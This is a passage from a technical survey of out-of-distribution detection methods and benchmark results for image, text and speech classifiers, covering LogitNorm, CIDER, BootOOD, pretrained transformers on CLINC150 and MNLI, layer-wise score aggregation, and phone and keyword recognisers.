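The logits (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) now have the same loss, so the network can reduce the loss only by changing the direction of the logits. The normalised logits have length 1/τ, where τ is a constant. If τ is too large, the loss stays high even when the logits have the best possible direction. For example, with ten classes and τ = 1, the loss cannot fall below 0.80. Wei and colleagues use τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10.

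After training, LogitNorm computes MSP from the unnormalised logits. In one example, an ordinary classifier gave both an ID and an OOD image a top probability of 1.0, while a LogitNorm classifier gave the ID image 0.66 and the OOD image 0.14. The method relies on OOD inputs having short logit vectors once training no longer rewards long ones. Nothing in the loss requires this, as with the word vectors of Shalev and colleagues.

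Wei and colleagues tested MSP on six OOD datasets and averaged the results over five training runs. Average FPR95 fell from 49.5% to 15.7% for CIFAR-10 and from 79.8% to 58.5% for CIFAR-100. They chose τ using random noise, so the gains do not come from tuning on the test datasets.

Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, found a smaller benefit from LogitNorm with a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100. LogitNorm had an average AUROC of 81.7%, compared with 75.3% for MSP on an ordinary classifier. But the energy score on the ordinary classifier reached 82.6%, so changing only the score helped slightly more than changing the training.

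### Spreading the classes apart

CIDER, the method that Ming and colleagues propose, trains features for distance-based detection. It is a form of contrastive training, which moves features of the same class together and those of different classes apart. A small additional network turns the features into a vector v with 128 entries, scaled to length 1. Each class has a prototype μ_c, also of length 1, which is a moving average of the vectors of its training inputs. The loss has two terms:

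compactness = average over inputs of −log [exp(v·μ_y/τ) / (exp(v·μ_1/τ) + … + exp(v·μ_K/τ))],

dispersion = average over classes i of log [average over other classes j of exp(μ_i·μ_j/τ)].

The total loss is the dispersion term plus twice the compactness term. The compactness term is an ordinary softmax loss with the prototypes as weight vectors, and it draws each input towards the prototype of its class. The dispersion term pushes the prototypes apart. With τ = 0.1, the dispersion term is 5 if every pair of prototypes is 60° apart and 0 if every pair is 90° apart.

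CIDER assumes that unknown inputs lie between the known classes. If a fox has features halfway between those of cats and dogs, it is 30° from each when the cat and dog prototypes are 60° apart and 45° from each when they are 90° apart, so greater dispersion makes the fox easier to detect. Greater dispersion does not help if the network gives foxes the same features as dogs.

Ming and colleagues compared CIDER with a standard contrastive loss that has no dispersion term, using nearest neighbours as the score for both. These are the AUROCs for CIFAR-100, with energy on an ordinary classifier for comparison:

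| OOD data | Energy, ordinary training | Standard contrastive | CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 85.3% | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| Textures | 80.0% | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 86.7% | 89.3% | 96.3% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 84.5% | 82.7% | 83.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 76.4% | 77.6% | 73.4% |
| Average | 82.6% | 86.1% | 87.7% |

Most of CIDER's lead over the standard contrastive loss comes from LSUN, and CIDER did worst of the three methods on Places365. None of these datasets tests the case that motivates the method, an unknown class that lies between two similar known ones.

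### Outliers made from the classifier's own features

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, also assume that difficult unknown inputs lie between the known classes, but they create examples there. They take the features of two ID images from different classes and mix them:

h_mix = a · h_i + (1 − a) · h_j,

with a random a between 0 and 1. This requires neither outside images nor a GAN.

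The method first trains an ordinary classifier until its features approach neural collapse, which takes about 70 epochs on CIFAR-10. If R is the distance of the class means from the overall mean and θ is the angle between them, the squared distance of a mixture of two class means from the overall mean is

R² · [1 − 2a(1 − a)(1 − cos θ)].

With ten classes, cos θ is −1/9, so an equal mixture of two classes is 0.67R from the overall mean. Wang and colleagues therefore want the features of unknown inputs to be closer to the overall mean than those of known inputs.

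The second stage continues training the classifier and adds three losses for the mixtures. Each mixture is assigned a target distance below R. The first loss trains a small additional network, discarded after training, to identify the target. The second penalises the squared difference between the actual and target distances, and the third penalises alignment between the mixture and the weight vectors of the known classes.

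One step fits the geometric argument poorly. The published algorithm scales each mixture to length 1 before applying these losses, which removes the difference in length that the formula predicts. The results also leave doubts about the explanation. Wang and colleagues tried several scores on the trained networks, with these AUROCs on near-OOD data:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
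|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the features | 92.4% | 43.1% | 74.8% |
| MSP | 89.2% | 82.3% | 84.2% |
| Entropy | 88.3% | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| Energy | 87.7% | 82.0% | 80.8% |

Using feature length to detect unknown inputs did worse than guessing on CIFAR-100, one of the three datasets, which suggests that the training doesn't reliably give unknown inputs shorter features. The losses still seem to help on CIFAR-100, since removing the two based on distance lowered AUROC by 4.2%.

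In the main comparison, Wang and colleagues use whichever score works best on each dataset. BootOOD reaches 84.2% on ImageNet-200, against 82.4% for LogitNorm and 80.7% for CIDER. On CIFAR-10 it reaches 92.4%, against 90.7% for nearest neighbours on an ordinary classifier, but it would have done worse than nearest neighbours with MSP instead of feature length. They say they chose the score on ID validation data, but ID data alone cannot show which score ranks unknown inputs lowest.

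BootOOD detected OOD inputs about as well as outlier exposure, without using real outliers. With ID as the positive class, its AUPR was 93.8% on CIFAR-10 and 84.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94.6% and 83.8% for outlier exposure. Its classifier was about as accurate as an ordinary one on CIFAR-10 (95.1% compared with 95.2%) and more accurate on CIFAR-100 (78.9% compared with 77.2%).

### Do tighter clusters help?

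CIDER's compactness term is based on the idea that tight clusters leave more room for unknown inputs. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) argues that making clusters tighter can hurt detection, citing a test of CenterLoss. This method adds to cross-entropy a penalty that grows with the squared distance between an input's features and the centre of its class.

Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss. With CenterLoss, the ratio of between-class to within-class distance rose from 2.5 to 7.5 and accuracy rose from 93.1% to 93.4%, but average AUROC fell from 94.8% to 93.7%. The drop in AUROC could be due to chance, because it comes from one training run of each version, and AUROC ranged from 92.1% to 94.5% across five runs with CenterLoss.

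The averages also include two kinds of OOD data, SVHN and random noise, that Ray had used to train the final detector, a small network that combines Mahalanobis distance with two other scores. The third OOD dataset, a selection of CIFAR-100 classes, is the fairer test. AUROC on this dataset was 90.8% without CenterLoss and averaged 89.3% over the five runs with it, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. This is better evidence that CenterLoss hurts detection, although there was still only one run without it.

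Ray suggests that tighter clusters compress the space between classes and make the covariance matrix harder to invert reliably. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the higher distance ratio, which indicates the classes were farther apart relative to their spread.

Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on their eight single-domain datasets with either cross-entropy or a standard contrastive loss, which draws images of the same class together. The average AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was lower with the contrastive loss than with cross-entropy, by about 5 points for other domains and 12 points for held-out classes of the same domain. For nearest neighbours, AUROC on held-out classes was almost unchanged, at 72.7% compared with 72.2%. The effect of the loss therefore depends on the score. The two losses also differ in ways other than how tight they make the clusters.

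Their remedy, teacher-guided training, makes the network keep differences between images that it does not need to predict the labels. The teacher is DINOv2, which detected images from other domains almost perfectly in their earlier test but did poorly on held-out classes. For each training image, they subtract the overall mean from DINOv2's features and then remove the component in the subspace spanned by its class means. The remainder, r, describes how images differ within a class. For example, if the two class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), an image with teacher features (0.8, 0.6) has r = (0, 0.6).

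A small additional network g then has to predict r from the features h of the classifier:

loss = −log p_y + λ · (1 − cosine of the angle between g(h) and r).

The second term preserves within-class variation, because g could not predict r if h contained only what the labels require. After training, the teacher and g are no longer needed. The method assumes that the directions along which known images vary in DINOv2's representation also help to detect unknown images. It uses no OOD images, but it draws on DINOv2's training on many other kinds of image.

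| Score on ResNet-50 | Other domains: cross-entropy | Other domains: teacher-guided | Held-out classes: cross-entropy | Held-out classes: teacher-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.0% | 84.3% | 73.0% | 76.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.2% | 95.6% | 72.4% | 77.6% |
| ViM | 90.8% | 95.3% | 73.7% | 78.0% |

The effective rank of the features rose in 39 of 40 train–test splits, for example from 4.5 to 47.0 for photographs of yoga poses. Classification accuracy improved slightly on average but fell by 4.1 points on the yoga dataset.

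Looser clusters alone may not explain the gain, because the added variation also contains information from DINOv2. When the classifier was itself initialized from DINOv2, teacher-guided training raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance for other domains only from 91.4% to 92.0%, which fits this interpretation. Yang and colleagues suggest that the network had little to learn from a teacher with the same architecture and initial weights.

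## Text classifiers

A text classifier receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a vector and updates these vectors layer by layer, so a text of 20 tokens has 20 vectors after every layer. The classifier pools these into a single feature vector h, either by averaging them or by keeping only the vector of a special token at the start of the text. The logits, the softmax and most detection scores then work as they do for images. ODIN's change to the input does not carry over directly, because tokens are discrete and cannot be adjusted slightly the way pixel values can.

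Most text classifiers now start from a pretrained transformer. The best known in this literature are BERT and its successor RoBERTa, which learned to fill in missing words in a very large collection of general text. Fine-tuning then trains the network on the labelled classes. Pretraining probably included text much like the OOD inputs, so *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) defines ID by the labelled dataset and not by the pretraining text.

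Label sets range from two sentiments to 150 types of customer request. With two classes, MSP lies between 50% and 100% and depends only on the gap between the two logits. For a classifier of film-review sentiment, MSP measures how clearly a text is positive or negative, so an enthusiastic restaurant review can score as high as an enthusiastic film review.

### New topics and new sources

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides the features of a text into semantic features, which vary with the label, and background features, which do not. When classifying the sentiment of film reviews, "best" is a semantic feature and "movie" is a background feature. A new topic or kind of customer request is a semantic shift, while a change of genre, style or source is a background shift, the paper's term for what the image literature calls covariate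 shift.

If the background features are independent of both the label and the semantic features, Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x) ∝ p · p(semantic | y) · p(y) ∝ p(semantic | y) · p(y).

The factor p is the same for every class, so it cancels. A background shift therefore does not affect an ideal classifier's class probabilities, which agrees with Long and colleagues' result for linear classifiers.

Arora and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa classifiers with MSP. For comparison, they fine-tuned a separate language model, GPT-2, on the ID texts and scored inputs by perplexity:

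perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token given the tokens before it).

A low perplexity means the text is easy to predict and therefore probably ID. The table shows six of the paper's 14 pairs of datasets. IMDB contains long film reviews by amateurs, SST-2 contains short film reviews by professionals, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses. SNLI and MNLI contain pairs of sentences, and the classifier decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI's sentences come from image captions, while MNLI's come from many genres.

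| ID data | OOD data | Shift | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, perplexity | Accuracy on ID, then OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 news topics | 36 other news topics | Semantic | 78.9% | 60.2% | – |
| 4 classes of Wikipedia article | 10 other classes | Semantic | 88.8% | 75.4% | – |
| IMDB | SST-2 | Background | 82.6% | 96.9% | 95.5%, 89.2% |
| SST-2 | Yelp | Background | 57.5% | 98.7% | 93.8%, 94.4% |
| SNLI | MNLI | Background | 75.6% | 96.7% | 90.1%, 77.9% |
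| MNLI | SNLI | Background | 56.1% | 75.7% | 84.8%, 80.4% |

MSP did better on both semantic shifts, and perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts. The background shifts were easy to detect from the words alone. Arora and colleagues trained a simple classifier on examples of both datasets, using only word counts, and it reached at least 96.7% on every background shift.

MSP detected some background shifts, mostly those that made the classifier less accurate. Across the 12 pairs, the correlation between the change in accuracy and the AUROC of MSP was about −0.75. The SST-2 classifier was slightly more accurate on Yelp than on its own test data, and MSP was close to chance at telling the two apart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) reports that some detectors did worse than chance on the same pair, and suggests that Yelp's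 longer reviews contain more clues to the sentiment, which makes the classifier more confident.

Perplexity also fails in some cases. In one test, Arora and colleagues added the phrase "and true is true" five times to the first sentence of each MNLI pair. Perplexity had an AUROC of 19.6%, far worse than the 50% expected from guessing, because repeated text is easy to predict and so has low perplexity. MSP reached 51.6%.

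### The first text results

The experiments with which Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced MSP in 2016 included several text classifiers, all small networks without pretrained transformers:

| Classifier | OOD data | AUROC | Average top probability on OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of IMDB reviews | Product reviews | 95% | 62% |
| Sentiment of IMDB reviews | Snippets of professional film reviews | 94% | 63% |
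| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 75% | 65% |
| 6 Reuters news subjects | 2 other subjects | 92% | 72% |
| 40 Reuters news subjects | 12 other subjects | 95% | 47% |
| Parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

The two sentiment results are surprisingly high for background shifts. Product reviews and film snippets are also positive or negative, so the labels still apply. But the simple classifier, which averaged word vectors learned from IMDB, evidently detected little sentiment in the new reviews, as its average top probability on them was not far above the minimum of 50%.

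Later experiments support this reading. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a similar classifier on IMDB and tested it on SST-2, which also consists of short professional reviews. Its accuracy fell by 16.3 points, while RoBERTa's fell by only about 3. Arora and colleagues found an AUROC of 82.6% for RoBERTa on this pair, which is also lower than the 94% from 2016. The early classifier probably detected the new source so well in part because it classified its reviews less accurately.

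The newsgroup labels are subjects, so a held-out newsgroup is a new class. Some of the 20 groups, such as those on PC and Mac hardware, are closely related, so a post from a held-out group can resemble posts from a known one. The Reuters classifiers did better at the same kind of task, but they used a different network, so the subjects may not explain the whole difference.

In part-of-speech tagging, the network labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. These labels describe grammar, so even a complete change of subject matter need not lower the top probability. Almost every word in a weblog still has a correct label, and the tagger was confident on weblogs. Tweets are further from newspaper style, and they contain hashtags and user names that fit newspaper categories badly.

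### Pretrained transformers

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues trained 11 classifiers on SST-2 and tested MSP on five other collections: newsgroup posts, image captions, news sentences and two sets of sentence pairs. Average AUROC was 49.3% to 72.5% for the seven classifiers without a pretrained transformer, 83.1% for a compressed version of BERT, and 88.1% to 88.7% for BERT and RoBERTa. The difference was largest on newsgroup posts, where a classifier based on word counts scored 17% and RoBERTa scored 90%. The word-count classifier was usually more confident about posts on motorcycles or computer hardware than about the film reviews in SST-2.

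It isn't clear why pretraining helps so much. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that higher accuracy doesn't fully explain it. The amount of pretraining text doesn't either, since BERT learned from about 3 billion tokens, while the GloVe word vectors that three of the weaker classifiers used came from about 840 billion. The researchers suggest that the variety of the text and the task of predicting missing words both contribute.

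With a threshold that caught 95% of OOD texts, the larger version of BERT still wrongly flagged 30.5% of film reviews on average, and RoBERTa flagged 43.0%. Most of the OOD texts expressed no sentiment, so they were an easier test for MSP than restaurant reviews would have been.

### Customer intents

A dialogue system has to identify the user's intent, such as getting a weather forecast or making a bank transfer. A request outside the system's list of intents is a natural example of an OOD input, and a system that fails to detect it could carry out the wrong action.

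CLINC150, which Larson and colleagues released in 2019, is a widely used dataset for this problem. It has 150 intents, with 15,000 training requests and 4,500 test requests. Another 1,000 test requests fall outside all 150 intents. These are short requests of the same general kind as the ID data, so a detector cannot succeed merely by recognising a different type of text, as it could with film reviews or newsgroup posts.

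Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, compared networks and scores on CLINC150, averaging over ten training runs:

| Network and score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, MSP | 91.5% | 43.9% |
| Convolutional network, MSP | 94.1% | 24.4% |
| Convolutional network, Mahalanobis | 95.2% | 27.8% |
| BERT, Mahalanobis | 97.3% | 12.5% |
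| RoBERTa, MSP | 97.1% | 12.5% |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 98.4% | 7.3% |

With a threshold that rejected 5% of valid requests, RoBERTa accepted about 125 of 1,000 unsupported requests using MSP and 73 using Mahalanobis distance. Even word counts reached an AUROC of 91.5%, so vocabulary alone is enough to distinguish many of the unsupported requests from the known intents.

The features of the fine-tuned RoBERTa were close to neural collapse. The average cosine similarity between two class means was 0, compared with −0.007 for complete collapse with 150 classes, and the similarity between a request and the mean of its own class was 0.96. In the convolutional network, the class means had an average similarity of 0.35. Podolskiy and colleagues argue that tight, well-separated clusters make Mahalanobis distance effective here.

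Most of the remaining errors were semantic. CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector accepted a request to read one. It also accepted a question about a celebrity's age, because one intent covers questions about the dialogue system's age. Some of the worst errors were mistakes in the dataset, such as a request for today's weather forecast that was labeled OOD even though there is a weather intent.

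Podolskiy and colleagues also tested label granularity on ROSTD, another collection of requests, whose 12 intents can be merged into three. With word counts, the AUROC of MSP rose from 94.2% with 12 classes to 98.0% with three, as one would expect if similar classes had been splitting the probability between them. With RoBERTa, it barely changed (99.3% and 99.2%), and Mahalanobis distance reached 99.8% with either set of labels. Merging labels didn't worsen detection here, although it made unseen dog breeds undetectable. ROSTD's OOD requests are mainly vague, subjective or emotional, so recognising them doesn't require fine distinctions between intents.

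### Does class training help?

Podolskiy and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the known intents consistently improved detection. Uppaal and colleagues found the opposite in most of their tests. They computed features for the ID texts with pretrained RoBERTa, without fine-tuning it, and applied Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance to those features. Nearest-neighbour distance uses no labels, and Mahalanobis distance uses them only to compute the class means.

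They compared these features with those of networks fine-tuned with ordinary cross-entropy or with a contrastive loss. They also included a contrastive method that Zhou, Liu and Chen proposed for text in 2021. The first two columns of the table show averages over seven tests in which newsgroup posts were ID and texts from another dataset were OOD. The last two show results on a single news dataset, with some topics as ID and others as OOD. All figures are AUROCs.

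| Training | Other datasets: Mahalanobis | Other datasets: neighbours | IMDB against SST-2: Mahalanobis | IMDB against SST-2: neighbours | New news topics: Mahalanobis | New news topics: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 96.7% | 55.0% | 81.6% |
| Cross-entropy | 96.3% | 94.9% | 89.3% | 86.5% | 87.7% | 92.5% |
| Contrastive | 96.4% | 94.6% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 87.7% | 92.5% |
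| Zhou and colleagues' method | 97.0% | 93.9% | – | – | – | – |

Without fine-tuning, detection was almost perfect when the OOD texts came from another dataset, but much worse when they covered new topics within the same dataset. This difference largely resolves the conflict with Podolskiy and colleagues, because the unsupported requests in CLINC150 resemble the ID requests in style but differ in what they ask for. DINOv2, trained without labels, showed the same pattern on images.

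The angles between feature vectors suggest why. Before fine-tuning, the means of the 20 newsgroup classes were only 1.5° apart on average, and a typical post was 4.3° from its class mean. All the posts formed one narrow cluster, and texts from other sources fell outside it. After one epoch of fine-tuning with cross-entropy, the class means were 91° apart and a typical post was 19.6° from its own mean. A text from another source could then fall between these looser clusters.

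Before fine-tuning, the class means of news topics are also close together, only 3.1° apart, but here the OOD texts come from the same source and fall inside the cluster. Fine-tuning separates the known topics and makes new ones easier to distinguish from them. The pretrained features already contained some information about topic, since nearest neighbours reached 81.6% while Mahalanobis distance was close to chance.

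Contrastive training made little difference. Zhou and colleagues' method did slightly better than cross-entropy when scoring used Mahalanobis distance and slightly worse when it used nearest neighbours. For the new news topics, the published figures for cross-entropy and the contrastive loss are identical on every metric, which may be a copying error. That test therefore does not show which loss is better.

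The pretrained network, however, cannot classify. Uppaal and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on its fixed features, but accuracy reached 61% after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of training the whole network. Stopping fine-tuning early is a compromise between detection and classification. At distinguishing newsgroup posts from RTE, a set of sentence pairs, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 95.5% after one epoch of one fine-tuning method and 91.9% after ten. An operator could also keep both networks, using the original for detection and the fine-tuned one for classification, with roughly twice the computation.

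Near-perfect detection is also not always desirable. With IMDB as ID, Mahalanobis distance on the pretrained features accepted only 0.4% of SST-2's reviews, yet the RoBERTa classifier that Arora and colleagues trained on IMDB labelled 89.2% of them correctly. A system using this detector would refuse almost all of SST-2's reviews, even though it could label most of them correctly.

### Combining layers

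Detectors usually take their features from the last hidden layer, where fine-tuning has its strongest effect. Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, found that this layer is rarely the best one for text. They combined the scores of all layers and tested the result on a new benchmark, MILTOOD-C. It has 27 datasets in English, French, German and Spanish, with 2 to 150 classes, and about 180 pairs of ID and OOD data. The ID and OOD texts in each pair are in the same language, because every detector could easily detect a change of language.

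Their best method has two steps:

1. At each layer, it finds the highest cosine similarity between the input and any training text. A BERT network with 12 layers thus gives 12 numbers.
2. It measures how central this list of 12 numbers is among the lists for the training texts. To do this, it projects all the lists onto many random directions. In each direction, it computes the share of training lists on either side of the input and keeps the smaller share. The score is the average over all directions.

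A list scores about 0.5 if it is in the middle of the training lists and 0 if it is beyond all of them in every direction. A text can therefore score low because its combination of similarities is unusual, even if the similarity at each layer is ordinary.

| Score | Average AUROC on MILTOOD-C |
|---|---|
| MSP | 83% |
| Energy | 83% |
| Mahalanobis, logits | 71% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 92% |
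| Highest cosine similarity, last hidden layer | 92% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers, combined by centrality | 81% |
| Highest cosine similarity, all layers, combined by centrality | 99% |

Applying Mahalanobis distance to the logits instead of the last hidden layer lowered performance by 21 points, so the final layer removed a lot of useful information from the features. Earlier layers may help because fine-tuning changes them less, which would leave them closer to the pretrained features that worked well for Uppaal and colleagues.

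The 99% is probably somewhat optimistic for new data. It is the best of 24 combinations of score and method that Darrin and colleagues compared on the same benchmark, and combining Mahalanobis distances in the same way did worse than using the last layer alone. Combining layers with an isolation forest, which measures how few random splits it takes to separate an input from the training data, gave more consistent results, reaching 94% with either Mahalanobis distance or cosine similarity.

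MILTOOD-C also takes its OOD texts from different datasets than its ID texts. A high average therefore shows that a detector recognises text from another source or task, but is weak evidence that it would detect a new intent within the same system. Darrin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can remove texts the classifier would have handled well.

BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, and RoBERTa's larger version has 355 million parameters. None of these experiments used the far larger language models that now handle many of the same tasks, so the figures may not apply to those models.

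### An inference classifier that accepts almost everything

Li and colleagues give a text example of detectors that fail almost completely. They used BART, another pretrained transformer, fine-tuned on MNLI to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. With the threshold set to accept 95% of MNLI's pairs, they tested MSP, MaxLogit, entropy and energy on SNLI, which uses image captions, and on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence from Wikipedia contains the answer to a question.

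| OOD data | MSP | MaxLogit | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 95.6% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| QNLI | 82.6% | 88.4% | 82.7% | 88.3% |

These figures are the shares of OOD pairs that the detectors accepted. The paper's main text gives a rate above 92% for QNLI, but the detailed results do not support that figure. On SNLI, the detectors did no better than one that ignores its input, which would also accept 95% of all pairs.

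Whether this is a failure depends on what the detector is for. SNLI comes from a different distribution than MNLI, so it is literally OOD. But it has the same three labels, and the MNLI classifier of Arora and colleagues correctly labelled 80.4% of its pairs, compared with 84.8% on MNLI. Rejecting all of SNLI would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. For mild covariate shifts, Li and colleagues recommend that many applications aim for a classifier that still works instead of a detector that flags the shift.

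QNLI is better evidence of a problem. A question makes no claim that another sentence could imply or contradict, so the three labels do not really fit. Arora and colleagues exclude such cases from their study, arguing that users usually know what task a model performs and rarely give it inputs meant for another. That is reasonable for a tool with a few trained users, but less so for a component that receives whatever the public or another program sends it. In that setting, the classifier would have answered more than four in five of the QNLI pairs as if they were ordinary inputs.

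The SNLI result also depends on which dataset the classifier learned from. When Arora and colleagues trained on SNLI and used MNLI as OOD, MSP's AUROC was 75.6%, compared with 56.1% in the reverse setup, and accuracy fell by 12.2 points rather than 4.4. The classifier trained only on SNLI's image captions had more trouble with the change of source than the one trained on MNLI's many genres, but its lower confidence also made the change easier to detect.

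## Speech and audio classifiers

Recordings, like texts, are sequences of varying length. Most speech systems cut a recording into overlapping windows, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart, and measure the energy of each window in several dozen frequency bands. One second of sound becomes about 100 vectors, called frames. The network computes features from frames much as a text network does from tokens.

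Some classifiers label every frame, usually with a phone, which is a single speech sound such as "s". Others give the whole recording one label. This can be a keyword, a speaker, a language, an emotion or, for synthetic speech, the system that generated it. Whether an unfamiliar recording belongs to a new class depends on the label set:

| Known classes | New word | New speaker | New language | Background noise |
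|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | Labels still apply | Labels still apply | Some phones may be new | Labels still apply |
| Keywords | New class | Labels still apply | Mostly new classes | Labels still apply |
| Speakers | Labels still apply | New class | Labels still apply | Labels still apply |
| Languages | Labels still apply | Labels still apply | New class | Labels still apply |
| Emotions | Labels still apply | Labels still apply | Labels still apply | Labels still apply |

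An input to an emotion classifier belongs to a new class only when someone expresses an emotion that is not among the classifier's labels. If the labels still apply, a change in the inputs is a covariate shift.

### From frames to one score

A detector needs one score per recording, so it has to combine the frames. Suppose a classifier gives a top probability of 0.95 in 90 frames of a recording and 0.40 in the 10 that contain an unknown sound. The average is 0.90, so close to 0.95 that the sound is easy to miss. The minimum is 0.40, but a single click could lower it just as much.

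The keyword classifier in *CircleMatch* (2026) compares every frame with several reference vectors per class. One of its ways of pooling the resulting scores e_t over T frames is

log[(exp(e_1) + … + exp(e_T)) / T].

If a keyword scores 5 in ten of 100 frames and 0 in the rest, the ordinary average is 0.5 and this formula gives 2.8, so a short word still noticeably raises the score of a long recording. In speaker recognition, the voice is present throughout, but any short stretch gives a noisy estimate of it. *HyVox* (2026) therefore averages the features of several three-second windows, and *Who Spoke When in Multi-Conversation* (2026) combines segments that seem to come from the same speaker.

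Averaging features can also erase the difference between ID and OOD sequences. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two vectors per sequence. ID sequences contain vectors near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and OOD sequences contain vectors near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no score computed from the average can separate them.

Their solution is attention pooling, a weighted average in which the weight of vector h_t is proportional to exp(β w·h_t). The method learns the direction w from ID data, and β controls how much more weight goes to vectors that point along w. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the ID vectors get weights of 0.98 and 0.02 and average to (0.96, 0.96). The OOD vectors get equal weights and still average to (0, 0). For each of many learned directions w, the detector measures how far the pooled vector lies from the pooled training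 data along w, then adds up the squared distances.

Hofmann and colleagues trained a network to recognise seven machines by their sound and used eight other machines as OOD. FPR95 was 36.4% with MSP and 22.4% with their method, but the two methods differ in both the pooling and the kind of score. A test on a network that summarises news articles isolates the effect of pooling better. Average FPR95 in that test was 39.7% with Mahalanobis distance on averaged features and 4.7% with attention pooling.

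### Phone recognition in noise

For the speech part of their 2016 experiments, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a recurrent network to turn recordings from TIMIT, a collection of spoken English sentences, into sequences of phones. The training method, connectionist temporal classification, needs only the correct sequence, not the timing of each phone. To make this possible, the network has an extra output, the blank symbol, which it predicts in most frames, so each phone appears only as a brief spike.

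The blank symbol makes ordinary MSP nearly useless, because a high probability of blank is little indication of whether the speech is familiar. Suppose the logits for blank, "s" and "t" are (8, 4, 0) in a clean frame and (8, 1, 0.5) in a noisy one. With the blank included, MSP is 0.98 for the clean frame and 0.999 for the noisy one, so the noisy frame wrongly scores as more familiar. Without the blank's logit, the clean frame stays at 0.98 and the noisy frame falls to 0.62. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore left the blank out when computing the softmax for detection.

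They then mixed the test recordings with eight kinds of background noise, such as traffic and restaurant sounds. People could still hear the speakers clearly, but the network made more than twice as many errors. MSP distinguished noisy from clean recordings with an AUROC of 98% to 100%. For Chinese speech, the AUROC was only 85%, even though those recordings came from a different collection and so differed from the English ones in voices and microphones as well as language.

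A second experiment used a network that noise hardly affected. It received 11 frames at a time and predicted the phone in the middle one, without a blank symbol. It mislabelled 29.69% of frames in the ordinary test data and 30.43% when noise was added. MSP's AUROC now ranged from 68% to 94% for the eight noises and was 79% for Chinese. The average was 80%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also added what they called an abnormality module to this network. They built it in three steps:

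1. They trained the classifier together with a decoder that reconstructs the input from the classifier's internal features.
2. They froze these layers.
3. They trained new layers to tell clean speech from speech with artificial white, pink or brown noise. The output of these layers is the detection score.

The module had an average AUROC of 97%. It reached at least 95% for every test noise, none of which was in its training data, and 90% for Chinese. However, the comparison favours the module, because MSP had no examples of abnormal speech to learn from. Some of the module's advantage may come from its noisy training examples and not from the reconstruction. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection in Vocoder Recognition via Latent Feature Reconstruction* (2024) later also used reconstruction for detection, but it reconstructs a network's features. Its classes are vocoders, the components that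 produce the final waveform of synthetic speech.

Results from the two phone recognisers suggest that output scores detect a shift less well when it barely harms classification. The recognisers differ in architecture and training as well as in robustness, so comparing them is not a controlled test, but Arora and colleagues found the same relationship across 12 pairs of text datasets. An operator who wants to detect a failing microphone before errors rise therefore needs a score that does not depend on the outputs alone.

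### Nearest neighbours for vocal sounds and keywords

Bukhsh and Saeed (2022), in *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues to two audio classifiers. One recognised six vocal sounds, such as coughs and sneezes. The other recognised 31 English keywords from the Multilingual Spoken Words Corpus. Both were MobileNets, small convolutional networks, with accuracies of about 90%. AUROC was as follows:

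| OOD recordings | Vocal sounds: MSP | Vocal sounds: neighbours | Keywords: MSP | Keywords: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other classifier's data | 76.41% | 89.61% | 95.53% | 98.80% |
| Voxforge (speech in several languages) | 94.22% | 94.28% | 95.92% | 98.94% |
| CREMA-D (emotional speech) | 91.64% | 95.53% | 95.79% | 99.25% |
| ESC-50 (environmental sounds) | 85.51% | 91.33% | 95.91% | 98.59% |
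| Spanish keywords | 76.86% | 90.91% | 87.81% | 93.11% |
| Speech Commands (English keywords) | 78.55% | 91.49% | 76.12% | 84.14% |
| Fluent Speech (spoken instructions) | 90.49% | 93.65% | 94.40% | 98.33% |
| Average | 84.85% | 92.40% | 91.64% | 95.88% |

Nearest neighbours beat MSP in every row, but the gap depends on the network. With EfficientNet-B0, another convolutional network, nearest neighbours averaged 96.87% on vocal sounds and MSP averaged 94.06%, so the gap shrank from 7.6 points to 2.8. For keywords, it shrank from 4.2 points to 3.0.

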